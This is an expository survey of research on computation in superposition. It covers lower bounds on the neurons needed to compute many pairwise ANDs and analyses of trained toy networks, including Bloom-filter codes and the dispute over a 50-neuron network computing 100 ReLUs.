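A network generally needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits in its parameters to compute m′ ANDs. If the number of layers and the precision are fixed, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, slightly fewer than Adler and Shavit's construction uses. The argument makes no assumptions about the activation function or the wiring, so changing them can't lower this bound.

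Some lists, such as "feature 1 and feature 2, feature 2 and feature 3" and so on, may need far fewer bits. But fewer than one list in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full length.

Nearly half of the 18,929 bits specify the order of the ANDs rather than which pairs are on the list. The order matters if later layers read each result from a fixed position. If those layers can be adapted to any order, the requirement drops to about 10,400 bits, or 37 neurons.

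A layer design that can put 1,000 features in any order needs at least 33 neurons, because specifying the order takes 8,529 bits. This bound holds even though a permutation involves no nonlinear computation. The gap between storing and computing therefore comes from requiring one design to be able to compute many different functions, and has little to do with nonlinearity.

### Networks that make mistakes

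The argument so far requires the network to be right on every input. If the network is allowed some errors, it can use the same weights for two tasks that differ on only one input, so counting all the tasks no longer gives a bound. Adler and Shavit solve this by counting only tasks that differ from one another on many inputs.

Suppose the network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, and take a set of tasks in which any two differ on more than 20%. The network's outputs then differ from its intended task on at most 10% of inputs and from every other task on more than 10%. We can therefore identify the intended task from the outputs alone by picking the closest one, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. So the weights must still contain enough bits to distinguish all the tasks in the set.

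With 1,000 features, 499,500 inputs have exactly two active features, and only 1,000 of those inputs make any AND on the list true. A layer that always outputs zeros is right on 99.8% of all these two-feature inputs, so Adler and Shavit measure errors only on the 1,000 that make an AND true. They also keep the pairs fixed and vary only their order, which gives 1,000! tasks.

If the network may err on 10% of these inputs, at least 800! of the tasks still differ enough to need different networks. Distinguishing them takes 6,567 bits, or 29 neurons, compared with 33 neurons when no errors are allowed. Even if the network may err on 40% of the inputs, the bound is 13 neurons.

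The bound becomes much weaker if the network may make errors and the order doesn't matter. Adler and Shavit prove that the number of bits must still grow in proportion to m′, but the constant in their proof is small, so for 1,000 ANDs the bound is only about 180 bits, or five neurons.

### Why the universal AND layer can be narrower

The universal AND results seem to break this limit. A million features have about half a trillion pairs. A square layer that could output the ANDs of all these pairs in any required order would need about 1.5 million neurons at 8 bits per weight. But when three features are active, the random layer described earlier makes all the ANDs readable with about 10,000 neurons, because its typical error doesn't depend on the total number of features.

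The universal AND task is always the same, so the weights don't have to specify which task to perform. Random weights can't contain information about a required list of ANDs. That information is in the read-off vectors, which are computed from the weights afterwards. Half a trillion read-off vectors with 10,000 entries each can hold far more than the roughly 19 trillion bits needed to specify the order of the ANDs.

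Adler and Shavit give another explanation for the difference. The original universal AND layer keeps its inputs and outputs separate, whereas their model has both in superposition. This affects the number of neurons, because a layer with separate inputs and outputs has rectangular weight matrices and therefore many more than n² weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Hänni and colleagues' version with superposed inputs is also narrower than the bound.

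Shi and colleagues say the important difference is that the task is fixed. They also rule out approximation as the reason the universal AND layer is narrower, because a threshold at 1/2 makes all its answers exact if every reading is less than 1/2 away from the correct value.

The saving disappears if the next layer needs a freely chosen list of ANDs, each represented in a fixed code. The network must then include the read-off weights for that list, and the counting argument applies to those weights.

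### Why the inputs have to be sparse

The lower bounds hold even when only two features are active, but the constructions depend heavily on sparsity. Extending Adler and Shavit's construction from two active features to s multiplies its size by a factor of order s·2^s·log m. The s·2^s part grows from 8 for two active features to 10,240 for ten.

A more efficient design might reduce this overhead, but the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, from the theory of algorithms, gives some evidence that a single layer needs at least some sparsity. The conjecture concerns the problem of deciding whether any two of N lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in N^(2−δ) steps, for any fixed δ above zero, once the lists are somewhat longer than log N.

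Two lists have no shared 1 exactly when the AND of their entries is false at every position. A layer that computed all these ANDs with fewer neurons than positions could speed up the comparison. The lists may contain any number of 1s, so the layer would have to work on inputs that aren't sparse. Adler and Shavit report that the conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute m′ ANDs on unrestricted inputs with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons.

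This is weaker support than the counting argument. The conjecture is unproven, and Adler and Shavit's source for its link to superposition is a private communication from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, which builds on his published work. The result also doesn't settle what several layers could compute.

### Exact constants for reading ANDs from a random code

The bounds above mostly leave constant factors open. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, also titled *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), finds these factors for the narrower problem described earlier, in which a separate threshold unit computes the AND of each pair of features from an n-dimensional vector. The feature directions are random, and the s active features are chosen at random. The results are compatible with the n²/log n limit because the list of ANDs is fixed and each unit has its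 own n weights, which are not included in the dimension count.

Each unit adds the readings of two features. The obvious threshold is 3/2, halfway between the noiseless sums for one and two active features. The noise in one reading has a standard deviation of about √(s/n). Most false alarms come from the roughly s·m pairs with one active feature, and they happen when noise raises the sum by 1/2 or more.

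We could require the expected number of wrong ANDs to go to zero. This number depends only on how often each pair fails, so we can treat the pairs as independent. The noise in a sum of two readings has a standard deviation of √(2s/n). If s is tiny compared with m, the largest of s·m independent values is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the largest noise value below 1/2 takes 16·s·log m dimensions, where log is the natural logarithm.

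The other possible requirement is that the probability that every AND is correct goes to one. The pairs share their readings, so there are only s active readings and about m inactive ones to consider. The largest noise among the active readings is negligible by comparison, so only the largest noise in a single inactive reading, about √(s/n) · √(2 log m), has to stay below 1/2. This takes 8·s·log m dimensions.

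Raising the threshold from 3/2 to almost 2 nearly doubles the margin against false alarms, which reduces both figures by a factor of four. The table gives all four figures as multiples of s·log m, and their values when m = s⁴.

| Requirement | Threshold | s tiny compared with m | m = s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors go to zero | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| No errors at all | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected errors go to zero | optimized | 4 | 13.3 |
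| No errors at all | optimized | 2 | 12.5 |

The third column holds in the limit where s and m/s both grow without bound and s grows more slowly than any power of m. At the other extreme, where log s and log m are nearly equal, all four figures are 32.

At realistic sizes, the limiting formula underestimates how many dimensions are needed. With 1,024 active features out of about 1.1 trillion, the formula for an optimized threshold gives about 57,000 dimensions. In simulations by Li and colleagues, 273,000 dimensions produced a fully correct result only 15% of the time. They calculate that 99% reliability takes about 1.5 times as many.

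#### Why errors come in groups

One bad reading of French can make many of the ANDs that include French wrong at once. In another simulation with the same numbers of features, a threshold of 3/2 and about 506,000 dimensions, all the ANDs were correct in 96% of 4,096 random trials. The calculated average was still 2.3 wrong ANDs per trial, which means an average of roughly 50 in the trials that had any.

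At more extreme sizes, sampling cannot estimate the expected number of errors. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, Li and colleagues found a width at which all 4,096 trials were perfect but the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of that expected number comes from cases too rare to appear in the sample.

An average over ANDs can mislead in the opposite direction. In the trials with 273,000 dimensions, 85% of inputs produced at least one wrong AND, and the expected number was 427. But the expected fraction of wrong ANDs was below 10⁻²¹, because in almost every pair neither feature is active, and those ANDs are easy to get right. n only has to grow faster than s for this fraction to go to zero, however many features there are. So a low average error is weak evidence that a network computes its ANDs reliably.

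These figures also assume that the active features are unrelated to the directions. Someone who knows the directions can choose active features that all push one reading the same way, so the interference grows in proportion to s instead of √s. With a threshold of 3/2, protecting against every such choice requires on the order of s²·log m dimensions.

### From capacity to mechanism

The counting bound can rule out some descriptions of a network. For example, a layer with 1,000 neurons and 8-bit weights has only 8 million bits, but specifying a freely chosen list of 10 million ANDs over 10 million features takes about 455 million. If that many ANDs are readable from the layer, they must follow a pattern with a much shorter description, or the read-off vectors must supply the missing information.

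The bound is harder to apply to a trained language model, because the model computes one function and the bound concerns a design that can compute many. Adler and Shavit argue that their result limits how far anyone can compress a model without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues object that this conclusion would require showing that the model's task meets the theorem's assumptions.

Adler and Shavit sketch one way to do so, which is to shuffle a text of r words in many different ways and train the same architecture on each version. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to substantially different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove this premise, and it seems doubtful to me for a network that learns general patterns. Every shuffle has the same word frequencies, and a network can learn little else from thoroughly shuffled text without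 memorizing it.

A small number of dimensions also doesn't show that a network computes in superposition. Li and colleagues describe a code that holds exactly s active features in 2s numbers, regardless of how many features there are, and still lets one threshold unit read each AND. Number the features, so that French is 1, code is 2 and bridge is 3. If French and code are active, form the polynomial

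(y − 1)²(y − 2)² = y⁴ − 6y³ + 13y² − 12y + 4

and store the four coefficients −6, 13, −12 and 4. The polynomial is zero at the numbers of the active features and at least 1 at every other whole number. To read the AND of two features, a unit adds the polynomial's values at their two numbers and checks whether the sum is below 1/2. For French and code, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0, and for French and bridge, it is 0 + 4 = 4. Both sums are linear functions of the stored coefficients, apart from a constant, so a single threshold unit can compute each one.

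The code requires high precision. With a million features and two of them active, a coefficient can be as large as 10²⁴, while the unit may have to detect a difference as small as 1. The coefficients are products of factors, so the code has no feature directions to add up. A layer much narrower than its number of features can therefore make all their ANDs available without representing the features in superposition.

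## What networks trained on absolute values and Boolean formulas learn

Most of the layers described so far have weights chosen by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. To test whether this process produces similar mechanisms, researchers have trained small networks on tasks whose features and functions they chose, so they could compare the learned weights with a known target.

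### Absolute values

The first such experiment came from Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Each input feature was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network had to output its absolute value. The network computes

y = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x) + b)

where x lists the m features and the inner ReLU acts on n neurons. One absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly this solution.

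Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons. They weighted the errors so that each feature counted 0.8 times as much as the one before it. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When they were very sparse, features shared neurons, and the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons served one feature and others served many.

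The total loss would have shown little of this. Forty neurons can compute 20 absolute values exactly, and the 20 most important features account for nearly 99% of the total weighting in the loss. Sharing neurons between features could improve only the remaining 1% or so, which means the evidence for sharing has to come from the network's weights.

In one network with limited sharing, Elhage and colleagues traced how the shared neurons worked. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then add half its activation to the output for |x₁| and twice its activation to the output for |x₂|.

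| Input | Neuron | Added to \|x₁\| | Added to \|x₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 alone | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 alone | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

The first feature interferes strongly with the second, but the second has little effect on the first. A second neuron, which fires when x₁ is positive, corrects this through a strong negative weight to the |x₂| output. If it subtracts 4 or more when x₁ = 1, the total is zero or negative, and the final ReLU outputs 0. This turns positive interference, which would increase the loss, into negative interference, which the ReLU removes.

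The repair can fail when both features are active. If the second neuron subtracts 6, then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give 5 − 6 = −1 for |x₂|, and the network misses that feature. Sparsity makes this rare. The inhibiting neuron must also help compute something else, because otherwise the two features would still take four neurons, as many as they need without sharing.

This account comes from inspecting the weights, and Elhage and colleagues explained a few small weights only tentatively. Switching off the inhibiting neuron would test the account directly. In the example, the output for |x₂| should then jump to 4 whenever x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. As Shi and colleagues point out, the tracing establishes the mechanism only for the network inspected. Most of that network's neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way, and a few pairs worked as described. It had neither a code for each feature nor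 a uniform pattern over all neurons.

### All pairwise ANDs from 1,000 neurons

The universal AND task allows a closer comparison with the theory because Hänni and colleagues had already designed layers for it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a trained linear read-off, to output the AND of every pair of 100 Boolean inputs. Exactly three inputs were active at a time. The inputs form 4,950 pairs, about five for each neuron. Most pairs have no active member, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with two, one and no active members count equally.

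In the trained layer, each neuron's weights take one of two nonzero values. A typical neuron gives about three quarters of the inputs a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which weight. Every neuron therefore responds to every input and contributes to every AND, whereas the sparse random subsets connect each neuron to only some of the inputs.

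The French and code features illustrate how this produces an AND. The neurons fall into four classes according to their weights from these two features. Class A has the positive weight from both, class B₁ only from French, class B₂ only from code, and class C has the negative weight from both. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, the activations are as follows.

| French | Code | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
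|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Newgas found that the trained read-off weights closely match this combination. This combination is also nearly the same as the sign-based read-off that Hänni and colleagues used for their untrained random layer. Other combinations of the four classes give the other functions of the two inputs, such as "exactly one of French and code".

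Other active inputs change each neuron's activation, but much of this change cancels out in the reading. If French is active and code is not, a neuron's weight from code has no effect, so classes A and B₁ have the same average activation, as do B₂ and C. The expected reading is therefore zero whatever else is active, unlike in the sparse construction.

Newgas gives an approximate argument for why training favours the dense layer. The dense layer averages each reading over all n neurons, while the sparse construction averages over only about (log m)⁴, however wide the layer is. Ignoring constants, the variance of a reading is s²/n in the dense layer and s/(√n (log m)²) in the sparse one, so the dense layer has less noise when few inputs are active and the layer is wide.

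That comparison applies to very large layers. At the size Newgas trained, the formula for p gives 0.67, which isn't sparse. The next table instead compares the representative dense weights with a sparse layer of 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, where each pair of inputs shares about ten neurons. The table gives the expected reading with three active inputs, followed by the typical random error.

| Members of the pair that are active | Sparse layer | Dense layer |
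|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |
| One | 0.2 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.12 |

The dense layer is worse than the sparse layer only when neither member is active. In that case, much of the noise comes from class C, which has about 62 neurons. If the three cases count equally, as they did in training, the overall error is about 0.08 for the dense layer and about 0.12 for the sparse layer, even after subtracting the best constant from every sparse-layer reading. So the dense solution fits the training objective better, at least compared with this simple version of the sparse one.

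Another possible cause is weight decay, which Newgas used throughout and which penalises the squares of the weights. One weight of 1 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred weights of 0.1, so the penalty favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training didn't produce the naive solution. The experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of lower error.

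The two exact weight values matter less than the density. When Newgas froze random first-layer weights and trained only the read-off, the loss was worse by only a constant factor. When the number of active inputs varied during training, the weights no longer fell neatly into two values, which makes sense because the best values depend on how many inputs are active. With the weights above, a fourth active input lowers the expected reading of a present pair from 1.05 to about 0.7.

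The circuit also depends on sparsity. With about ten or more active inputs, particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs, training often produced a layer that just added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. This gives 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when only one is. It is the best linear approximation without a constant term, in that it has the smallest squared error when the three cases (both, one or neither active) count equally. In other runs, the first layer hardly changed from its random starting point, and training fitted the outputs by adjusting the read-off.

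Freezing the first layer tests whether training it is necessary. It doesn't test the account of the trained layer, which rests on the weights and on the match between the classes and the read-off. The read-off is part of the trained network and its values are the outputs, so this network certainly uses the ANDs. It is less clear whether any part of it belongs to French. About 750 neurons have a positive weight from French, about 750 have one from code, and about 562 have both. A neuron in class A for one pair is in class C for another, so the layer can't be usefully divided into codewords.

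### Reading codes from the signs of the weights

The problem is different for a network trained on a particular list of ANDs, because its weights have to specify the list. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit examined two-layer networks trained on Boolean formulas made up of pairwise ANDs, called clauses. They propose that such networks work by *feature channel coding*, in which a set of neurons serves as the code for a feature, and inputs that have to be combined are connected to the same set.

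They look for these codes using only the signs of the weights, without running the network. The following made-up network, which has five neurons and computes "French and code, or bridge and dog", shows what they look for.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | + | + | + | − | − |
| Code | + | + | + | − | − |
| Bridge | − | − | + | + | + |
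| Dog | − | − | + | + | + |

French and code have positive weights to neurons 1, 2 and 3, which form the channel for their AND. Bridge and dog share neurons 3, 4 and 5. If the weights are 1 and −1 and every bias is −1, French with code activates three neurons. French with dog activates only neuron 3, which belongs to both channels, and French alone activates none. An output unit that adds up the neurons' activations and fires at 2 or more therefore gets all three cases right.

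Neuron 3 looks hard to interpret on its own because it responds to any two of the four inputs. The whole table is easy to read, though, since the inputs of each clause have matching rows. These matching rows are output channels like those Adler and Shavit designed.

Matching signs can also occur by chance. If the signs were random, any two inputs would both have positive weights to about a quarter of the neurons, so a few shared positive weights are not evidence of a channel. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found channels for pairs in the formula more often than chance predicts. Adler and Shavit cite this as a case where one of their designed mechanisms appeared in ordinary trained networks.

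The pattern breaks down as the formulas grow. The counting bound implies some such limit, and overlap between channels also becomes harder to avoid. Suppose each clause has a random channel of 10 neurons in a layer of 100. With 10 clauses, the chance that any two channels share at least half their neurons is only about 3%. With 100 clauses, about three pairs do. An input from one clause in such a pair, combined with an input from the other, then activates at least half of both channels, which is hard to tell apart from a true clause with some noise. Training can find better codes than random ones, but those also fail once there are enough clauses.

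A count of signs is correlational evidence. It relates the weights to a formula the researchers already know, and it ignores the sizes of the weights, which could strengthen a channel or cancel it. A more direct test would be to reverse the signs in one channel and check that the network then fails on that channel's clause and hardly any other. The result should depend on how much the channels overlap. In the made-up network, losing neurons 1 and 2 would disable French-and-code and leave bridge-and-dog intact, but losing neuron 3 would weaken both.

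The method would find no such channels in Newgas's layer, even though that network also computes pairwise ANDs and has clearly positive and negative weights. Every pair of inputs there shares positive weights to more than half the neurons, and no pair stands out. This may be because a formula depends on only some pairs, while the universal task treats all pairs alike, so training on it wouldn't favor connecting French with code more closely than with bridge. But the networks also differ in size, outputs and training, so this comparison can't show that the task is the cause.

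Recognising a fixed list of name pairs is another problem of this type. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network built by hand to tell valid combinations of first and last names from invalid ones, and tests whether a trained network works the same way. The trained network only partly used the handmade mechanism. Hand-built solutions are therefore useful hypotheses about trained networks, but a network trained on the same task may combine them with other mechanisms.

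### Codes that work like a Bloom filter

The clearest case of separate codewords comes from a task without ANDs. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer ReLU network to identify the few active tokens in a large vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector, and the input is the sum of the active tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network must divide all the output probability equally among the active tokens, so it has to detect whether a token is present and ignore the size of its multiplier. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so the features reach the layer already in superposition, unlike in the absolute-value and universal AND experiments.

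A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set in a small amount of memory. It assigns each possible item a few random positions in a long row of bits. To store a set, it switches on the positions of every item in the set. To check whether an item is in the set, it tests whether all of that item's positions are on. Items in the set always pass, and an item outside the set passes only if the stored items happen to have switched on all of its positions, which is called a false positive.

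For example, suppose each of 10,000 tokens is assigned 20 positions in a row of 300, and ten tokens are active. Together they switch on about half of the row. An inactive token is mistaken for an active one only if all 20 of its positions are on. This happens to at least one token on roughly 1 input in 200. Doubling both the row and the number of positions per token reduces the rate to a few in a billion. The width needed therefore grows only logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls. Linear read-offs from nearly perpendicular directions scale less well, since halving the typical interference takes about four times as many dimensions.

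Gibson found that the trained network's input weights form two separate groups, which give each token a sparse code of this kind. The weights from the neurons to the outputs also form two groups. A neuron has a large negative weight to a token's output exactly when that token has a large positive weight to the neuron.

The negative output weights are consistent with the neurons correcting for overlaps between tokens. When two active tokens share a position, their contributions add up, but a Bloom filter records only whether the position is on. A ReLU can remove the excess, because x − ReLU(x − 1) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. A direct connection carries the input past the neurons to the output, so the neurons only have to subtract. When Gibson rewrote the values before and after the layer in terms of positions, the values at active positions varied widely before the layer and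 fell in a narrow range after it. The subtraction does part of the job of the rounding steps in the deeper constructions, since it removes the effect of overlapping codewords before anything uses the result.

The network's mistakes also support the explanation. On rare inputs, one extra token receives about the same probability as the active ones, and in the examples Gibson examined, the active tokens covered that token's code completely. Tokens with all but one position covered received much smaller probabilities, all similar to one another. In a further sample of random inputs, no inactive token received a high probability unless its code was fully covered. Codes read from the weights therefore predict which wrong token the network will report on a given input, which is stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights alone.

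It also reverses the usual advice to avoid interference. When features are active together, overlap between their codes helps, because fewer positions are switched on and an inactive token has fewer ways to pass. But the codes as a whole must still differ enough to tell the tokens apart.

Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. Its large weights vary in size, whereas those in Gibson's designed version all have the same value, and it gives the active tokens more equal shares than the analysis predicts. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, which studies a similar network that outputs the ReLU of each input, reports nearly the same gaps. In both cases, the trained network performs better than the designed networks.

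The evidence for the Bloom filter so far comes from observing weights, activations and errors on ordinary inputs, without editing the network's internals. The study of the ReLU network went further. It moved one feature's hidden values onto the neurons of another feature's codeword, and the output switched to the second feature. An equivalent test of the Bloom filter would take a token with all but one of its positions on and switch on the missing one. If the explanation is right, that token should then receive a full share of the probability, even though it is absent from the input.

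## The dispute over 100 ReLU functions from 50 neurons

The previous section ended with a network in which an edit turned one feature's output into another's. That network comes from the third in a series of papers. The first paper presented a network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The second traced that network's success to a side effect of the architecture, and the third reported that a different training objective produced a network that does seem to compute in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

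### The original network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, needed a network with known mechanisms. They were testing a method that splits a network's weights into a sum of components, ideally one for each mechanism, so that only a few components matter on any input. Their test network has 100 input features. Each feature is nonzero on 1% of inputs, with a random value between −1 and 1. The network works as follows:

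1. A fixed random matrix E gives each feature a direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and adds up the active ones.
2. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and writes its result back into the same space.
3. A residual connection, which carries the original vector past the neurons, adds it to their result.
4. The transpose Eᵀ reads off one output per feature by taking the dot product with that feature's direction.

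The target for each feature is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection supplies roughly xᵢ, so the neurons have to supply 100 ReLUs.

The baseline assigns one feature to each of the 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 features. An ignored feature causes no error when it is negative and an error of xᵢ when it is positive, so its average squared error when active is 1/6. The other features have no error, so the average loss over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083 per active feature.

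The trained network did better than this baseline and treated all 100 features almost identically. When a feature had the value 1, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. Several neurons contributed to each feature, and those neurons also contributed to other features. The decomposition method found a separate component for each of the 100 functions. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components at random, the output changed little as long as the components for the active features remained.

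This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments hadn't settled whether it did. (Newgas's paper on "compressed computation" is about a different task.)

### What the residual connection adds to the task

The residual connection doesn't supply exactly xᵢ, because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular. Suppose the directions for French and code have a dot product of 0.03. If French has a value of 1 and code has a value of 0, the residual connection alone gives an output of 1 for French and 0.03 for code. The correct output for code is 0, so the neurons have to supply −0.03.

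Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked out what this means for the whole task. If W₁ and W₂ are the neurons' input and output weights, the network computes

Eᵀ(Ex + W₂ ReLU(W₁Ex)) = EᵀEx + EᵀW₂ ReLU(W₁Ex)

The first term on the right is fixed, and only the second involves the neurons. Let M = I − EᵀE, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting the fixed term from the target x + ReLU(x) leaves

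ReLU(x) + Mx

as the neurons' real task. The mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, since every direction has length 1. Its other entries are typically about 0.03 in size, and they add a little of every active feature to every other feature's target.

With a plain one-layer network trained on ReLU(x) + Mx, Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original results. They then varied M:

- **No mixing.** With M = 0, the trained network did not beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
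- **Random mixing.** A matrix of random numbers gave a similar advantage to the one that comes from E, and a symmetric random matrix matched the original results almost exactly.
- **Amount of mixing.** As the typical size of M's entries rose from 0, the loss fell until the entries were about 0.03. Beyond that it rose again.
- **Removing the mixing after training.** When a network trained with mixing continued its training on clean targets, its loss went straight back to the baseline level.

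The last experiment matters because the network did not keep the good solution, which it could have done if the mixing had only helped training find it.

Bhagat and colleagues also found that networks trained with each feature active on less than about 5% of inputs did well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Braun and colleagues had not seen this dependence because they tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it. Networks trained on dense inputs learned a different solution, in which they computed the ReLU properly for about half the features and added a roughly constant amount to the outputs of the others.

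### Why a harder target gives a lower loss

A calculation with one active feature at a time shows how extra terms in the target can reduce the error.

The network's output is a linear function of its 50 neurons' activations. The 100 output patterns produced by setting one feature at a time to 1 therefore lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions. The clean target is 100 perpendicular patterns of length 1, so the squared errors add up to at least 50, whichever 50 dimensions the outputs occupy. The baseline's squared errors add up to exactly 50, so no network of this kind with 50 neurons and no biases can do better on these inputs.

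Sharing neurons can match the baseline but not improve on it. For example, a network could output 1/2 for every active feature and spread small errors over the other outputs. The active feature's squared error is then 1/4, and the interference adds at least 1/4 more. The average error is therefore at least 1/2, the same as in the baseline, where half the features are perfect and half have an error of 1.

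Mixing breaks the tie because it makes some combinations of features more important than others. For positive inputs, the target is (I + M)x. With 1,000 dimensions, I + M stretches some combinations to about 1.5 times their length and shrinks others to about 0.3 times. A network with 50 neurons can keep the 50 most stretched combinations and drop the rest, which leaves much less than half of the squared error.

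If the neurons do this perfectly and stay inactive for negative inputs, the loss is about 0.065, well below 0.083. The output for an active feature with the value 1 would be about 1.63, close to the 1.6 that Braun and colleagues observed. In this estimate, a moderate amount of mixing is best because the reduction in loss grows in proportion to the size of M's entries, while the error from the part of M that the network fails to reproduce grows with their square. The estimated loss is lowest when the entries are about 0.02 or 0.03, depending on whether M is symmetric.

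Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that size, while interference was too strong in smaller spaces. In a much larger space, the directions would be so close to perpendicular that both M and the network's advantage would almost disappear.

The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 directions that I + M stretches most. Multiplying the output and input weights gives a matrix that preserves about 50 directions and strongly weakens the rest, with a sharp drop around the fiftieth. The entries of this matrix also correlate strongly with those of M.

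### How strong the case against the first network is

The experiments without mixing convincingly show that the low loss was not evidence of computation in superposition. As Bhagat and colleagues note, comparing that loss with 0.083 was not quite fair, because 0.083 is the figure for the clean task. With the mixing included, a network that gives one neuron to each of 50 features has a loss of about 0.108, even with the best possible output weights. The trained network's advantage was therefore larger than it seemed, but it was an advantage in fitting the mixture.

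The explanation of the mechanism is less certain. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M alone, using a factorization in which the input weights can't be negative. It beat the 0.083 baseline over a range of mixing strengths, but its loss stayed above the trained network's and its weights were less sparse. They say they did not fully reverse-engineer the model. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs, without error bars. This is a minor problem for the result at M = 0, which the limit of 50 neurons predicts, but a bigger one for details such as the exact mixing strength at which the loss is lowest.

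In the first network, each feature's response still comes from a combination of neurons that it shares with other features. All 100 outputs also bend at zero roughly as a ReLU should, although they are too small. Someone could reasonably call this poor-quality computation in superposition. But the mixing is what makes sharing useful in this network, so the network is weak evidence about whether networks learn to share neurons in order to compute more functions.

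Similarly, decomposing the network into one component per feature doesn't show that each component is a separate nonlinear computation. A purely linear map from 100 sparse features can also be split into 100 components, one for each input.

### Punishing large errors

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). They also removed the random directions, which made no difference. The new network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and 100 outputs, and each input is active 2% of the time. When trained on squared error, the network still computed ReLU for only half the features. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead.

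The table assumes that one feature is active with the value 1 and that a network with shared neurons spreads its interference equally over the other 99 outputs. Each error is the total over all outputs, averaged over the choice of active feature.

| Solution | Output for the active feature | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features served, 50 ignored | 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
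| Neurons shared, scaled for squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Neurons shared, scaled for fourth power | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

The first two solutions have the same squared error. Raising the errors to the fourth power makes one error of 1 count far more than many small ones. In the last row, the other 99 outputs are each wrong by about 0.08, which gives a large total squared error but a total fourth-power error near zero.

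Once several features are active together, the two solutions no longer tie under squared error, and the baseline does better. If French is 1 and code is −1, they cancel on any neuron they share, and the French output loses part of its signal, which doesn't happen with dedicated neurons. In the new experiments, more than two thirds of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, so the training loss penalizes sharing.

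The calculation also helps explain an apparent conflict with the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, which learned to share neurons under squared error. Those networks end in a ReLU that removes negative interference. The networks here have no final ReLU, so all interference counts as error.

### Even errors across all the features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly each network's errors are spread across features using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, the coefficient is 1. The network trained on squared error had a coefficient of 0.999. Networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 had coefficients between 0.028 and 0.046, which varied by at most 0.003 between random starting points. The fourth power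 is not special, as one would expect if the two solutions tie at squared error.

Similar errors across features do not by themselves show computation in superposition, because the first network also treated its features alike. The evidence is stronger for this network because the target contains no mixing that it could exploit, and because it performs far better than the baseline. The baseline, which computes half the features exactly and ignores the rest, has a fourth-power loss 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the outputs of the ignored features only reduces this to 26 times.

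The advantage depends on the measure, though. The last row of the table suggests that a network of this kind can have a higher total squared error than the baseline. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's plot shows the new networks with much lower squared error than the baseline, but it includes a feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, so it leaves out the interference with inactive features.

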